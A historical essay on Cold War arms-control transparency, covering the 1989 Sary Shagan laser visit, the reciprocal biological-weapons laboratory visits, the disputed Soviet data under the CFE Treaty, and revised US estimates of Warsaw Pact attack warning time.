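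The group took over 1,000 photographs without interference. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*) that he had concluded from the spacing of the radar's sensors that it could only give early warning. He called the radar a treaty violation but not a threat.

The CIA had already reached much the same view. Hoffman recounts that in June 1986 its analysts correctly concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in the warning network, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The visit could only confirm this judgement, which stayed secret until 2000. It could not settle the legal dispute, which was about the radar's location. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in construction in October 1987, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the radar be dismantled. The Soviet government admitted the violation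 in 1989, and demolition had begun by September 1990.

### Ten Americans at Sary Shagan

Velikhov finally brought visitors to the laser on 8 July 1989. The ten Americans included Cochran, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, three members of Congress and two journalists. Bill Keller reported in the New York Times that none was a laser specialist and that the trip was arranged too late for them to consult one. His report is among the articles on The Living Moon's *Russian Military Outposts*.

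The visitors' notes, which Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, published as fact sheets, combine what the resident scientists told them with what they could see:

| | Ruby laser system | Carbon dioxide laser |
|---|---|---|
| Average power at source | 19 lasers of 5 watts each | 20 kilowatts |
| Pulses per second | 10 | 60–100 |
| Power reaching the final mirrors | not given | 1–2 kilowatts |

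Both beams left the building through the same pair of movable mirrors. The visitors could see that neither these mirrors nor the 30-centimetre mirror that directed the carbon dioxide beam to the pair was cooled. This matters more than the laser's power, which a host can misstate. An uncooled mirror absorbs part of any beam that strikes it, and a weapon's beam would ruin it, so the Soviets could not have made the site dangerous just by installing a stronger laser.

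The computer ran on 1960s technology and read punched cards. The staff had used the lasers to track aircraft fitted with special reflectors out to 60 or 70 kilometres, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously. An empty underground hall about 70 metres long lay nearby. Engineers had begun building it around 1970 for a powerful laser driven by chemical explosions, then abandoned it. Velikhov told the visitors that the site had started as a weapons project and conceded that its research could "in principle" help someone design an anti-satellite weapon.

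Von Hippel calculated that the beam leaving the site was about as intense as sunlight. The group concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. They also found it about 1,000 times weaker than MIRACL, an American chemical laser in New Mexico. US agencies had written in 1985 that the Soviets were probably developing a 2-megawatt carbon dioxide laser, though the uncensored text does not place it at Sary Shagan. The laser the Americans saw was also a carbon dioxide laser, but its beam had at most a thousandth of that power when it left the building.

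The general who oversaw the laser centre took the American claims in good humour. "In this case, you exaggerated," he told the visitors, according to Keller. "We write the same kind of things about you."

### Why the estimate did not change

Pentagon intelligence analysts reviewed the group's videotape within four days. A spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Rick Oborn, then said there was "no change in our estimate" and that the tape confirmed what the Pentagon had been saying for four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon arms control official, complained that the visitors had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military effort.

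Gaffney's objection had merit. The agencies thought that at least a dozen laser test facilities and ranges were directly involved in the Soviet high-energy laser effort, and that over 90 other organizations did laser research that might contribute to it. They had identified two suspicious facilities at Sary Shagan alone, and the public record does not show which of them the Americans toured. The hosts would not discuss their other work on the range or describe the centre near Dushanbe, Tajikistan, where the Pentagon had already shifted its attention. Anyone who had read the Central Committee's note two years earlier could have predicted Gaffney's objection.

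Later evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. Steven Zaloga, a defence analyst, wrote in Jane's Intelligence Review in 1997 that the Soviets had also built a 1-megawatt gas laser at Troitsk, near Moscow, and a prototype of another kind at Storozhevaya, in the Caucasus. According to his article, also on The Living Moon, the equipment the Americans saw was a sensor for aiming the main beams of a larger complex, Terra-3, which never became a practical weapon. The Soviet program was therefore large, and the visitors had seen only part of it, but Sary Shagan did not pose the threat the Pentagon had described.

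Oborn's claim that the tape *confirmed* the estimate is much harder to defend. An analyst could reasonably say that the tape did not rule out a stronger laser elsewhere on the range, but a video of a weak laser with uncooled mirrors is not evidence for a strong one. If this tape confirms the estimate, it is hard to imagine what the Soviets could have shown to count against it.

The Pentagon also had money at stake, since it was asking for $94.5 million that year for anti-satellite work under SDI and cited Soviet anti-satellite capability as a justification. Von Hippel guessed, without giving a calculation, that the site had earned SDI an extra $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*. A motive to exaggerate does not prove that the analysts were insincere. The Soviets also had a separate anti-satellite interceptor that the Pentagon considered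 operational, so a planner could have left the laser out of the threat assessment and still asked for the money.

The Pentagon's public wording began to soften before the visit, so it is hard to credit the visit for the change. In 1985 the Pentagon had written that the lasers could attack satellites "today". In the year or so before the visit, Keller reported, it was already describing Sary Shagan less certainly, as a place where the Soviets were believed to be developing lasers for strategic purposes. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Military Power 1990* (1990), the first edition to appear a full year after the visit, still listed at least one laser at Sary Shagan that "may have sufficient power" to damage some unprotected satellites in low orbits. That is roughly what the agencies had thought in secret in 1985. The visit may still have made it awkward for officials to return to the bolder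 claim.

The visit's most likely effect was on Congress, though nobody has shown that it changed any votes. Representative John Spratt, one of the visitors, said that intelligence experts had long doubted the laser's power but had voiced their doubts only in classified briefings. Members of the House Armed Services Committee had now seen the building for themselves. Von Hippel and Cochran used what they had seen to argue for a ban on testing MIRACL. The House had included the ban in its defence bill, but the Senate had not.

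### A Soviet look at an American laser

The United States returned the gesture on 16 December 1989. Ambassador Yuri Nazarkin led ten Soviet scientists and negotiators through a laboratory near San Clemente, California, where the company TRW was building Alpha, a laser that SDI officials hoped to put on a satellite. The visitors wore sterile suits and spent about three hours with the equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989). They climbed inside the 50-foot vacuum chamber that held the laser but did not see the laser run.

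The Soviets at Sary Shagan had denied having a weapon, but on this visit the Americans were displaying a promising one, so a candid tour might well have given Soviet planners more to worry about. US officials nevertheless hoped the tour would win support for a proposal they had just made in Geneva for each side to visit the other's laboratories regularly. They wanted these visits to lead to annual data exchanges. Regular visits would have partly answered Gaffney, because they can show changes that a single visit cannot.

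### The biological laboratories

Biological weapons were a harder test of transparency than the Sary Shagan laser. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of germ weapons but permitted research on defences against them, and it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western governments learned how large the program was when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. After British and American leaders confronted Gorbachev, the three governments arranged a series of visits.

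In January 1991 an American and British team toured four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described how officials at Obolensk, south of Moscow, kept the visitors out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine and argued with them over access to a chamber for explosive aerosol tests. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, and their superiors then contradicted them. The team left more convinced than before that the Soviets had an offensive program.

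At the biological laboratories, unlike at Sary Shagan, greater openness strengthened the visitors' worst assumption, because that assumption was largely true and the hosts' evasions were themselves evidence for it. Accurate disclosure can reassure military planners only if it shows that the threat is small.

Soviet officials paid their return visit that December. They went to the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Dugway test range in Utah and Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where the United States had made biological weapons until Richard Nixon ended the program in 1969. Ken Alibek, then a deputy head of Biopreparat, had believed for years that the American program continued in secret. He recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that one suspicious building at Fort Detrick turned out to contain salt for icy roads. The derelict equipment at Pine Bluff helped persuade him that the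 Americans had stopped. But his superiors wanted a report to the contrary, because the supposed American program justified their own. Alibek left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States.

By his account, he had planned against the worst case as a senior official but gave up that assumption after seeing the evidence, while his organization did not. This complicates the common view that both sides came home with their suspicions intact. A defector's memoir is not the best evidence of what he thought at the time, but this part fits what happened next. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet program had existed and ordered an end to it, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits. Their statement gave visitors to non-military sites broad rights, including unrestricted access, samples and interviews with staff.

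These rights did not resolve the doubts. British and American teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994 and still saw more production capacity than they thought peaceful work required. Russian teams then inspected commercial plants in both Western countries. One was in Vigo, Indiana, where the US Army had prepared to make anthrax bombs during the Second World War and the drug company Pfizer had later made antibiotics. The Russians reportedly took the old plant as a sign of spare capacity for weapons. The governments had planned to visit military laboratories next, but they could not agree on the rules, and no such visits took place.

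### What a visitor to a laboratory can and cannot judge

Visitors could not determine the purpose of the equipment at these sites by inspecting it. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Testing a vaccine against inhaled anthrax requires a sealed chamber in which animals breathe in the bacteria, and the same chamber could be used to test a weapon. INF inspectors did not have to determine purpose, because the treaty banned SS-20 missiles regardless of their intended use.

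Lasers are harder to assess than missiles but easier than biological laboratories, because their purpose is ambiguous but physics limits what a given installation can do. The whole complex at Sary Shagan had a power supply of 5 megawatts, and its carbon dioxide laser turned about 5 percent of the energy it used into light. Even with everything else switched off, a laser of that efficiency could have produced only about 250 kilowatts, an eighth of the 2 megawatts that the US agencies feared. A laser that stored energy or burned chemical fuel could have exceeded this limit, but it would have needed different equipment that a visitor would have had a fair chance of noticing. Inspectors can't use a similar calculation to rule out weapons production at a vaccine plant, because a plant that can supply a whole population already has more than enough capacity for weapons.

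Visits to research sites also could not be checked against a declared total. The Soviets had declared 650 SS-20s at listed sites, so each inspection tested part of a claim about the whole force. They never declared how many laser laboratories they had or what each was working on, so a visit to one left planners to guess about the rest. (Inspectors of AI laboratories would face much the same difficulty.) Inspectors could also watch a crew crush a missile, but they cannot confirm that scientists have lost the knowledge to make a weapon.

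Cochran thought that regular publication would have done more than the tours. He told a Soviet reporter that the Americans would not have needed to visit if Moscow had published the kind of information that Washington did. This slightly overstates Washington's openness, since its own analysts' doubts about the laser were classified. Publication would also have met the same objection as the tours unless outsiders could check that the list of laboratories was complete.

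## The 1990 treaty on conventional forces and the disputed Soviet figures

In January 1973, twelve NATO countries and all seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, met in Vienna to negotiate cuts in the troops facing each other in Central Europe. NATO claimed that the Pact had a large advantage there and the Pact denied it, but nobody could check the figures. Disagreement over the size of the Pact's forces remained the main obstacle until the talks closed in February 1989, according to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate report on the treaty that replaced the talks.

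In December 1985 the Western countries proposed setting the dispute aside. The Americans and Soviets would make small cuts first, and intensive monitoring would help the two alliances agree on a count. The Pact replied that so much inspection was excessive for such a modest agreement. Each position was reasonable by itself, but together they prevented a deal, because the Pact would not admit inspectors for small cuts and NATO was unlikely to accept large ones from a starting figure it did not believe.

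NATO's distrust may well have been justified. Papers that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published in 1991 cite press reports that a US intelligence study had concluded that Soviet officials deliberately understated the number of Pact troops in Central Europe. The study was reportedly based on documents from a Polish colonel who spied for the CIA.

In January 1989, shortly before the talks closed, the Pact published figures for both alliances' weapons and claimed that they were about equal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that US and NATO officials called this statistical sleight of hand. They complained that the Pact had credited NATO with American forces assigned to missions outside Europe and had counted both sides' navies, which would hardly matter in a war in Central Europe. Two weeks later, Washington found the figures usable.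 This was largely consistent with the earlier complaint, which was mostly about how the Pact had compared the two alliances. Even without the naval figures, the data included the Pact's own count of its tanks and guns.

The Soviet declaration of forces for mid-1988 seems to have been fairly accurate. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director, told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in July 1991 that US estimates for that period had roughly matched what the Soviets acknowledged. No NATO inspector had checked the Soviet numbers, but American analysts had been counting the same forces for years. They therefore learned little from the declaration, although it committed Moscow to a number.

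### What the treaty counted and how inspectors were to check it

Negotiators began work on a new treaty in March 1989 and concentrated on equipment instead of troops. NATO wanted to limit the weapons the Pact would need for an invasion, and thought a ceiling on troops would be very hard to define and verify. The leaders of 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990.

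The treaty covered the territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, which left out North America and Soviet Asia. Within this zone each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single country could hold much more than a third of the two alliances' combined limits. The Soviet Union accepted a limit of 13,150 tanks.

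The negotiators had to agree on a definition of a tank before they could count them. NATO originally proposed a minimum weight of 26 tonnes, while the Pact wanted to include anything over 16 tonnes. They settled on a minimum of 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Without a shared definition, a country could have left hundreds of light tanks off its declaration without lying.

Each country had to declare its holdings every year, down to the brigade, regiment or independent battalion, and state where each unit was based. If a unit's holdings changed by more than 10 percent, the country had five days to report it. An inspector visiting a regiment would therefore have a recent number to check.

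The number of inspections a country had to accept depended on how many units and sites it declared as holding equipment limited by the treaty. In the treaty's first 120 days, the quota was 20 percent of this total. It then fell to 10 percent a year for the three years in which countries would destroy their surplus, returned to 20 percent for another 120 days, and settled at 15 percent a year. Countries could not refuse these inspections. Inspectors could also watch any destruction of equipment without this counting toward the quota.

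A country that suspected hidden weapons at an undeclared place could ask for a challenge inspection. The host could refuse, but it then had to give all reasonable assurance that no equipment limited by the treaty was there. This right was weak, though it was more than the INF Treaty offered. Kerr thought repeated refusals would themselves raise suspicion.

Some experts estimated in 1991 that if the Soviets exceeded the limits by about 20 percent at declared sites, seven inspections would give a 75 percent chance of detecting it and eleven would give 90 percent. These figures roughly fit a simple model in which one site in five holds an excess that inspectors would recognise. The chance that *n* random visits all find nothing wrong is then 0.8ⁿ, or about 21 percent for seven visits and 9 percent for eleven. The Soviets were due to receive about 180 visits in the first four months, so they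 could hardly have spread that much cheating across their declared sites undetected.

The model, however, depends on an excess being obvious. Ten extra tanks at a regiment might belong to a neighbouring unit visiting for an exercise, and ten missing ones might be at a repair depot. Since the treaty limited tanks instead of banning them, a single extra one did not prove a violation. The arithmetic also does not account for tanks that a country hides outside its declared sites.

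### The exchange of November 1990

The countries first exchanged data on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. Delegations laid out books of figures on tables in the Hofburg palace in Vienna, and officers collected copies. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told senators that such information would have been very valuable to him when he was a NATO commander.

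The Soviet figures for ground equipment in the zone had dropped sharply since 1988:

| Soviet holdings | 1 July 1988 | 1 August 1990 | 18 November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |
| Artillery pieces | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 |

In less than two and a half years, the declared total had fallen by 77,910 items, or 55 percent. US officials did not believe the lower total and told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviets had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items, including at least 6,000 tanks and about 3,000 combat aircraft.

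Soviet diplomats answered that their army had destroyed the equipment or taken it away. They said that since 1989 it had destroyed, exported or converted over 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. They added that nobody should have been surprised. The chief of the Soviet General Staff had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent Washington detailed figures on 13 October. At the 1991 hearing, Senator Richard Lugar pointed out that the November declaration also differed from Shevardnadze's figures. He suggested that this was because the Soviets had continued to withdraw equipment. The table supports this explanation, since declared Soviet holdings fell by another 11,648 items between August and November.

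Kerr's explanation was that the Americans had fallen behind. Their analysts slowly built up a picture of Soviet forces from many scattered observations, a method that suited an army that barely changed from year to year. They followed the first withdrawals in 1989, but in 1990 the equipment moved so fast that they could not tell which units it had come from, and Kerr said they "essentially lost" their place. Most Soviet equipment in the zone was kept in sheds, while the depots in the east kept much of theirs in the open, so a satellite could photograph a tank arriving in Siberia without analysts knowing which shed in Ukraine it had left.

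The Soviets also had a reason to cheat. A country had to destroy whatever it held above its limits, and the US government intended to calculate that surplus from the country's own declaration, so the Soviets would have one fewer tank to destroy for each one they left off the list. Lugar asked whether the Soviets had lied to avoid destroying equipment or whether US intelligence had made errors so serious that nobody could trust it to monitor the treaty, and both suspicions were partly right.

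### How large was the gap?

The US government reviewed its evidence, and the gap shrank. Officials and senators have since given very different figures for the remaining gap, partly because they were counting different things.

| Items | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 20,000–40,000 | US estimates in November 1990, minus the Soviet declaration |
| 2,000–3,000 | The gap after US intelligence revised its estimates in January 1991, according to a later official account |
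| 1,600–1,800 | Equipment that the CIA described in July 1991 as reaching depots late or undergoing destruction after the signing |
| About 18,000 | Undeclared equipment in the zone at signature, according to a text in the Senate report of November 1991 |
| About 4,000 | The part of the 18,000 for which the same text claims "smoking gun" evidence |

Jesse Helms, the leading opponent of the INF Treaty, probably wrote the Senate text, which refers to "one of my questions" and quotes Powell's reply to "Senator Helms". The text belongs to the report's additional views, though people sometimes treat it as a dissent. Helms voted with the rest of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to approve the treaty, 19 to 0. The text accuses the Soviets of deliberate fraud and asks the Senate to attach a condition to its approval.

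The figure of 18,000 reportedly came from comparing an estimate of the equipment that about 900 units and sites in the zone had held with a count of what had turned up in the depots beyond the Urals. Most of the equipment in the depots was in the open, but analysts had to estimate how much each unit or site had held and when that equipment had left. The 18,000 therefore seems to include a great deal of equipment that had certainly left the zone by 1991 but that analysts could not show had left by 19 November 1990.

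The firmer figure of 4,000 is closer to the other accounts. The text attributes both its numbers to public testimony by James Woolsey, the chief US negotiator, but the passage it quotes contains neither. Woolsey spoke of about 1,000 undeclared aircraft, a figure that fell to about 800 after the Soviets corrected their list, and of about 800 pieces of ground equipment. He also mentioned a further group "in the very low thousands" that some evidence suggested the Soviets had not destroyed or removed in time. If that means about 2,000, the total is a little under 4,000.

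At the July hearing Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control intelligence, said that between 800 and 1,000 pieces of ground equipment had reached the eastern depots about a month after the signing, and that nobody could now prove where they had been at the signing. Analysts had also seen about 800 undeclared items being destroyed inside the zone after the signing. The Soviets had probably counted these among the 10,900 they claimed to have already destroyed. In conversation they had used the phrase "written off". Kerr's best judgement was that the declaration listed the forces Moscow intended to have in the zone by the time the treaty took effect.

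The smaller figures are more convincing as a count of what the Soviets demonstrably left out. They rest on equipment that analysts had seen or could trace, and Woolsey and MacEachin both gave their evidence publicly. The gap probably did not close as neatly in January 1991, however, as the later official account suggests. In July 1991, Senator Joseph Biden said it had been shrinking "in recent months" and that some of it remained.

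On the declared data, the Soviets would have to destroy 19,670 items, and adding the 18,000 would raise that to 37,670. The text also argued that the omission was militarily significant, because Powell had told Helms that smuggling 15,000 pieces of equipment back into the zone would be militarily significant. This does not follow, because Powell was talking about weapons that the Soviets might secretly bring back toward NATO, while the 18,000 had, by the text's own account, moved away from NATO.

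The committee adopted a compromise condition that required the government to keep seeking clarification, and to seek further Soviet reductions if the president found that the Soviets had held more than they declared. In the *Senate Debate on the Resolution of Ratification*, one senator went further and proposed that the United States not be bound by the treaty until the president certified that the Soviets were not violating it.

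Washington revised its own estimate downward, which is the important fact for the question of worst-case planning. The Soviets had declared 71,645 items, including aircraft and helicopters, so the original gap implied an American estimate of roughly 92,000 to 112,000. Within months the analysts had abandoned most of the difference. Inspections cannot explain the revision, because inspectors had no right to visit until the treaty took effect in July 1992. The analysts also had not corrected the figure from their own satellite evidence before the exchange. Kerr told the senators that the review had compared all the available evidence with the Soviet claims, so the declaration at least gave the analysts something to test.

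This is a better result for transparency than the INF declaration produced, but a limited one. The Soviets had removed the equipment, and American analysts might eventually have corrected their figure without any declaration. The old figure also seems to have been out of date rather than deliberately inflated for safety. Kerr thought inspectors would have let him follow the withdrawal much more precisely.

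### The tanks beyond the Urals

The Soviets moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment out of the zone in 1990, according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. This broke no rule, since nobody had yet signed the treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) says the Soviets withdrew the equipment because Gorbachev had promised cuts of his own, the new governments of Eastern Europe wanted Soviet troops out, and the Soviet military wanted to save its weapons from destruction. US officials had expected the treaty to make the Soviets destroy some 100,000 pieces, but the actual figure was about 23,000.

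NATO might have prevented this by proposing a freeze on weapons at the start of the talks. It considered doing so, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, but a freeze would have kept Soviet forces in Eastern Europe just as people there were trying to get rid of them. NATO members also wanted to give or sell some of their older weapons to countries outside Europe. Since 1988 the United States had transferred 700 tanks from its European stocks to Egypt, sold 220 to Gulf states and shipped 450 to its own forces in the Gulf. These transfers contradict the statement in *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* that no other country had moved such weapons out, although they were tiny compared with the Soviet transfers.

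An accurate declaration of the weapons remaining in Europe could not show NATO what the Soviets planned to do with the rest. American planners at first treated the stored weapons as a reserve for a larger wartime army. They came to see them as less threatening, without a new count, after hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 and the Soviet state began to collapse. That November Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that before the coup attempt the weapons had probably been essential to Soviet plans for mobilization. Now, he wrote, the army might need more of them to replace worn-out equipment, and might not have the money to maintain them at all.

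Powell's answers to the committee raise a similar problem. He credited the changed situation in Europe, "as codified by the CFE Treaty", with allowing Bush to lower the alert status of many strategic nuclear weapons and cancel the development of mobile ICBMs. These were force decisions, but Bush announced them in September 1991, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and ten months before the first inspection. The treaty may have made the new situation look more permanent, but that does not show that the data persuaded anyone to stop assuming the worst.

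### The divisions that joined the navy

The Soviet military had also kept some equipment in Europe but reassigned it to other forces. It had assigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given more weapons to a new coastal defence force. Together these units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The troops who guarded nuclear missiles received nearly 1,800 more armoured vehicles. Moscow argued that none of this equipment counted, because the treaty did not cover naval forces and the missile guards were internal security troops. Every other signatory disagreed about the naval units. The treaty limited all ground equipment based in the zone except what it specifically exempted, and it did not exempt tanks that belonged to a navy.

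The other countries could discover this from the Soviets' own data books, without satellites or spies. The entries accurately showed where the tanks were and who commanded them, which exposed the evasion. Because the Soviet military listed the divisions under the navy instead of leaving them out, its critics had the names of the units and the number of weapons to dispute.

The data revealed a second advantage for Moscow. In October a Soviet negotiator had told other delegations to expect about 1,600 units and sites open to inspection, but the books listed fewer than 1,000. The inspection quota was a share of this total, so the Soviets would face about 180 inspections in the first four months instead of 320. Much of the drop came from units that had sent away all their treaty-limited equipment.

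The discovery did not increase American trust in the Soviets. In December Woolsey flew to Moscow, where Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov refused to count the naval weapons. Woolsey told him that Washington would accept this "over my dead body". In February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Baker later complained to his Soviet counterpart that only one of the 22 countries that signed had changed the rules.

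That June, Moscow gave way and promised to reduce its forces by as many items as it had assigned to the naval units, taking half from inside the zone and half from beyond the Urals. The naval units kept their equipment and remained exempt from routine inspection. NATO countries could request only challenge inspections of them, which Moscow could refuse. Moscow also promised to destroy or convert, by the end of 1995, at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east, and not to store the others in sets that could equip whole formations. Inspectors would not attend the destruction, but Moscow would leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it.

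Russia inherited this promise and was late in keeping it. By late 1995 it had destroyed 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery systems, less than a third of the promised total, according to the Jamestown Foundation. General Dmitri Kharchenko blamed the cost and asked for more time. He said the weapons were no threat because weather and neglect had ruined them. The other countries accepted a new deadline of 2000. In return Russia offered documents and visits by experts, and agreed to display its weathered tanks with their hatches and engine covers open to aid satellite photography.

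### From inspection to collapse

NATO countries expected to make more than 300 inspections in the treaty's first 120 days and about 270 over the next three years. By 1995 the treaty's members had destroyed about 50,000 pieces of equipment, according to RFE/RL. The major disputes of those years were about obligations that governments openly said they could not or would not meet. In autumn 1995 Belarus, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Russia announced that they could not carry out the treaty's terms on time.

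Russia objected most to the limits on its northern and southern flanks, where the treaty allowed it only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units. Gorbachev had accepted these limits before the Soviet Union broke up. In June 1993 Defence Minister Pavel Grachev demanded that they be revised and said his generals wanted them raised by 400 tanks and 2,420 armoured vehicles. This was unlikely to reassure NATO planners, but they knew where Russia wanted more forces.

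In 1999 the members negotiated a revised treaty in Istanbul that replaced the limits on the two old alliances with limits on individual countries. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia kept the promises it had made there, which included withdrawing its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia wanted the revision in force and objected to NATO's expansion. In December 2007 it suspended its participation in the original treaty, including the inspections and the annual data exchange.

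NATO countries kept sending Russia their own data until 2011, hoping it would return to the treaty. Russia formally left on 7 November 2023, and NATO governments announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty. By then Russia had fought a war in Georgia and twice invaded Ukraine. If NATO planners had gone back to assuming the worst about Russia, the invasions explain it far better than the missing data.

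## Why NATO stopped planning for an attack at two weeks' notice

More than a year before the CFE countries exchanged any data, American analysts had raised their estimate of how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare an attack. In 1984 they thought the Pact could launch a large invasion of Western Europe after 10 to 12 days of preparation. By September 1989 they expected it to need 40 to 50 days. This is the clearest move away from a worst-case assumption in the Cold War records, and Soviet force cuts explain much more of it than agreed openness does. Some of the change, though, came from the analysts' decision to report the preparation time for a different kind of attack.

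### The two attacks NATO prepared for

NATO kept its forces highly ready during the 1980s because of two scenarios, according to *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds*, a November 1989 Los Angeles Times report on a classified study for the defence secretary. In one, known as the "standing start" or "bolt out of the blue", Warsaw Pact divisions would attack with almost no preparation. In the other, they would mobilize for only two weeks before attacking.

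US intelligence had examined both kinds of attack in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984). The analysts sorted larger attacks by the number of "fronts" involved. "Front" was the Soviet term for a wartime group of several armies with its own aircraft.

| Attack, 1984 estimate | Divisions | Shortest preparation | More realistic preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | a few at first | 1–2 days | not given |
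| Two fronts | 44 | 5–6 days | 7–10 days |
| Three fronts | about 60 | 8–9 days | 10–12 days |
| Five fronts | 85–90 | about 15 days | up to 21 days |

The analysts thought the Warsaw Pact was unlikely to attack from a standing start. Soviet divisions in East Germany were not fully manned in peacetime, and their supply and communications units were not set up for a sudden attack. Commanders who usually took days or weeks to prepare a major exercise would have had to start a war with no notice, which the analysts thought could easily lead to chaos. They expected the Pact to prefer to attack with at least three fronts, and they believed they could tell policymakers about the preparations within a day or two after they began.

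All of these times rest on the assumption that the Pact would go from peacetime routine to war in one "crash" effort. The analysts thought this unlikely too, because they expected a severe crisis first, during which both sides would gradually raise their readiness. They conceded that the crash assumption was an "artificial construct" that had given NATO a "worst case" for warning time. Readers had treated the resulting numbers as the "bottom line" of earlier estimates, although the analysts thought they had little relevance in a crisis.

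The times also left out training. Most Soviet divisions in the western USSR had only a fraction of their soldiers in peacetime and would have needed reservists to fill their ranks. The analysts calculated that bringing these units to the minimum standard for an offensive would take about 30 days, plus time to move them. So in 1984 they already had evidence for a much longer warning time, but they kept it out of the headline figures.

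### From two weeks to seven

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would make military cuts that no treaty required. It would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, and it would withdraw six tank divisions and 5,000 tanks from Central Europe. It later raised the number of tanks to 5,300, half of the Soviet tanks there.

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (February 1989) was the first estimate to take account of the speech. It came from analysts who thought the Soviets needed at least two to three weeks to prepare the forces they already had in Central Europe for a sustained offensive. The analysts expected the withdrawals to lengthen this time but did not say by how much.

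In September 1989, the Director of Central Intelligence issued an update to the 1984 warning estimate. It covered two versions of a Pact attack, one with three fronts in the first wave and one with four, and gave separate times for an attack with and without training for the reservists.

| Days of preparation | Three fronts in the first wave | Four fronts in the first wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 estimate, no training | 10–12 | not given |
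| Before the Soviet cuts, no training | 7–14 | 14–21 |
| Before the Soviet cuts, with training | 14–21 | 28–35 |
| After the Soviet cuts, no training | 9–16 | 18–25 |
| After the Soviet cuts, with training | 35–45 | 40–50 |

The analysts considered the four-front attack with trained reservists the most likely, so 40 to 50 days became the main estimate. It replaced an estimate of 10 to 12 days for a smaller attack without that training, so comparing the two directly exaggerates how much the Pact had changed.

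A fairer comparison uses the three-front attack throughout. The midpoint of the estimated range for preparation time rose from 11 days to about 17 when the analysts began to count training, and then to 40 when they allowed for the Soviet cuts. By this measure, the cuts account for more than three quarters of the increase.

Gorbachev's cuts mattered so much because they moved tanks east and left the Soviet army dependent on its slowest units to replace them. Before the cuts, the Soviets could build a three-front attack mainly around divisions already in Eastern Europe. Afterwards, the analysts thought, Soviet planners would want reinforcements from the western USSR equal to about two more fronts before attacking at all. Those reinforcements were the undermanned divisions whose reservists needed weeks of training.

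Without training, however, the time needed to mobilize and move three fronts hardly changed between 1984 and the end of the planned cuts, at 10 to 12 days in the first estimate and 9 to 16 in the last. The analysts thought the Soviets would regard an attack with untrained reservists as highly risky, but they could not rule out a four-front attack of this kind after as little as 18 to 25 days. A strict worst-case planner could have used the same estimate to justify continued preparation for an attack at two or three weeks' notice.

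The analysts had begun to lead with the attack they thought most likely instead of the fastest one they could imagine. This is close to the definition of giving up worst-case planning. They made the change partly because they had better evidence and partly because they had never much believed in the fast attack.

### Why the published figures differ

The four estimates from these months look inconsistent mostly because they measure different things. The February estimate of two to three weeks was the time needed to prepare only the Soviet forces already in Central Europe, before any cuts. The September estimate of 40 to 50 days was for a larger attack that drew on forces in the western USSR, and it assumed the Soviets would complete the cuts.

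In the study that the Los Angeles Times described in November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the DIA agreed on an estimate of "some 33 to 44 days" of warning in the most likely circumstances. The newspaper did not explain the calculation. The estimate may be the 35 to 45 days for a three-front attack after the cuts, minus a day or two for noticing the preparations. It may instead describe the autumn of 1989, when the Soviets were about halfway through the cuts, since it is also roughly halfway between the September figures for a four-front attack before and after them. Either way, the study confirms the size of the change in warning time.

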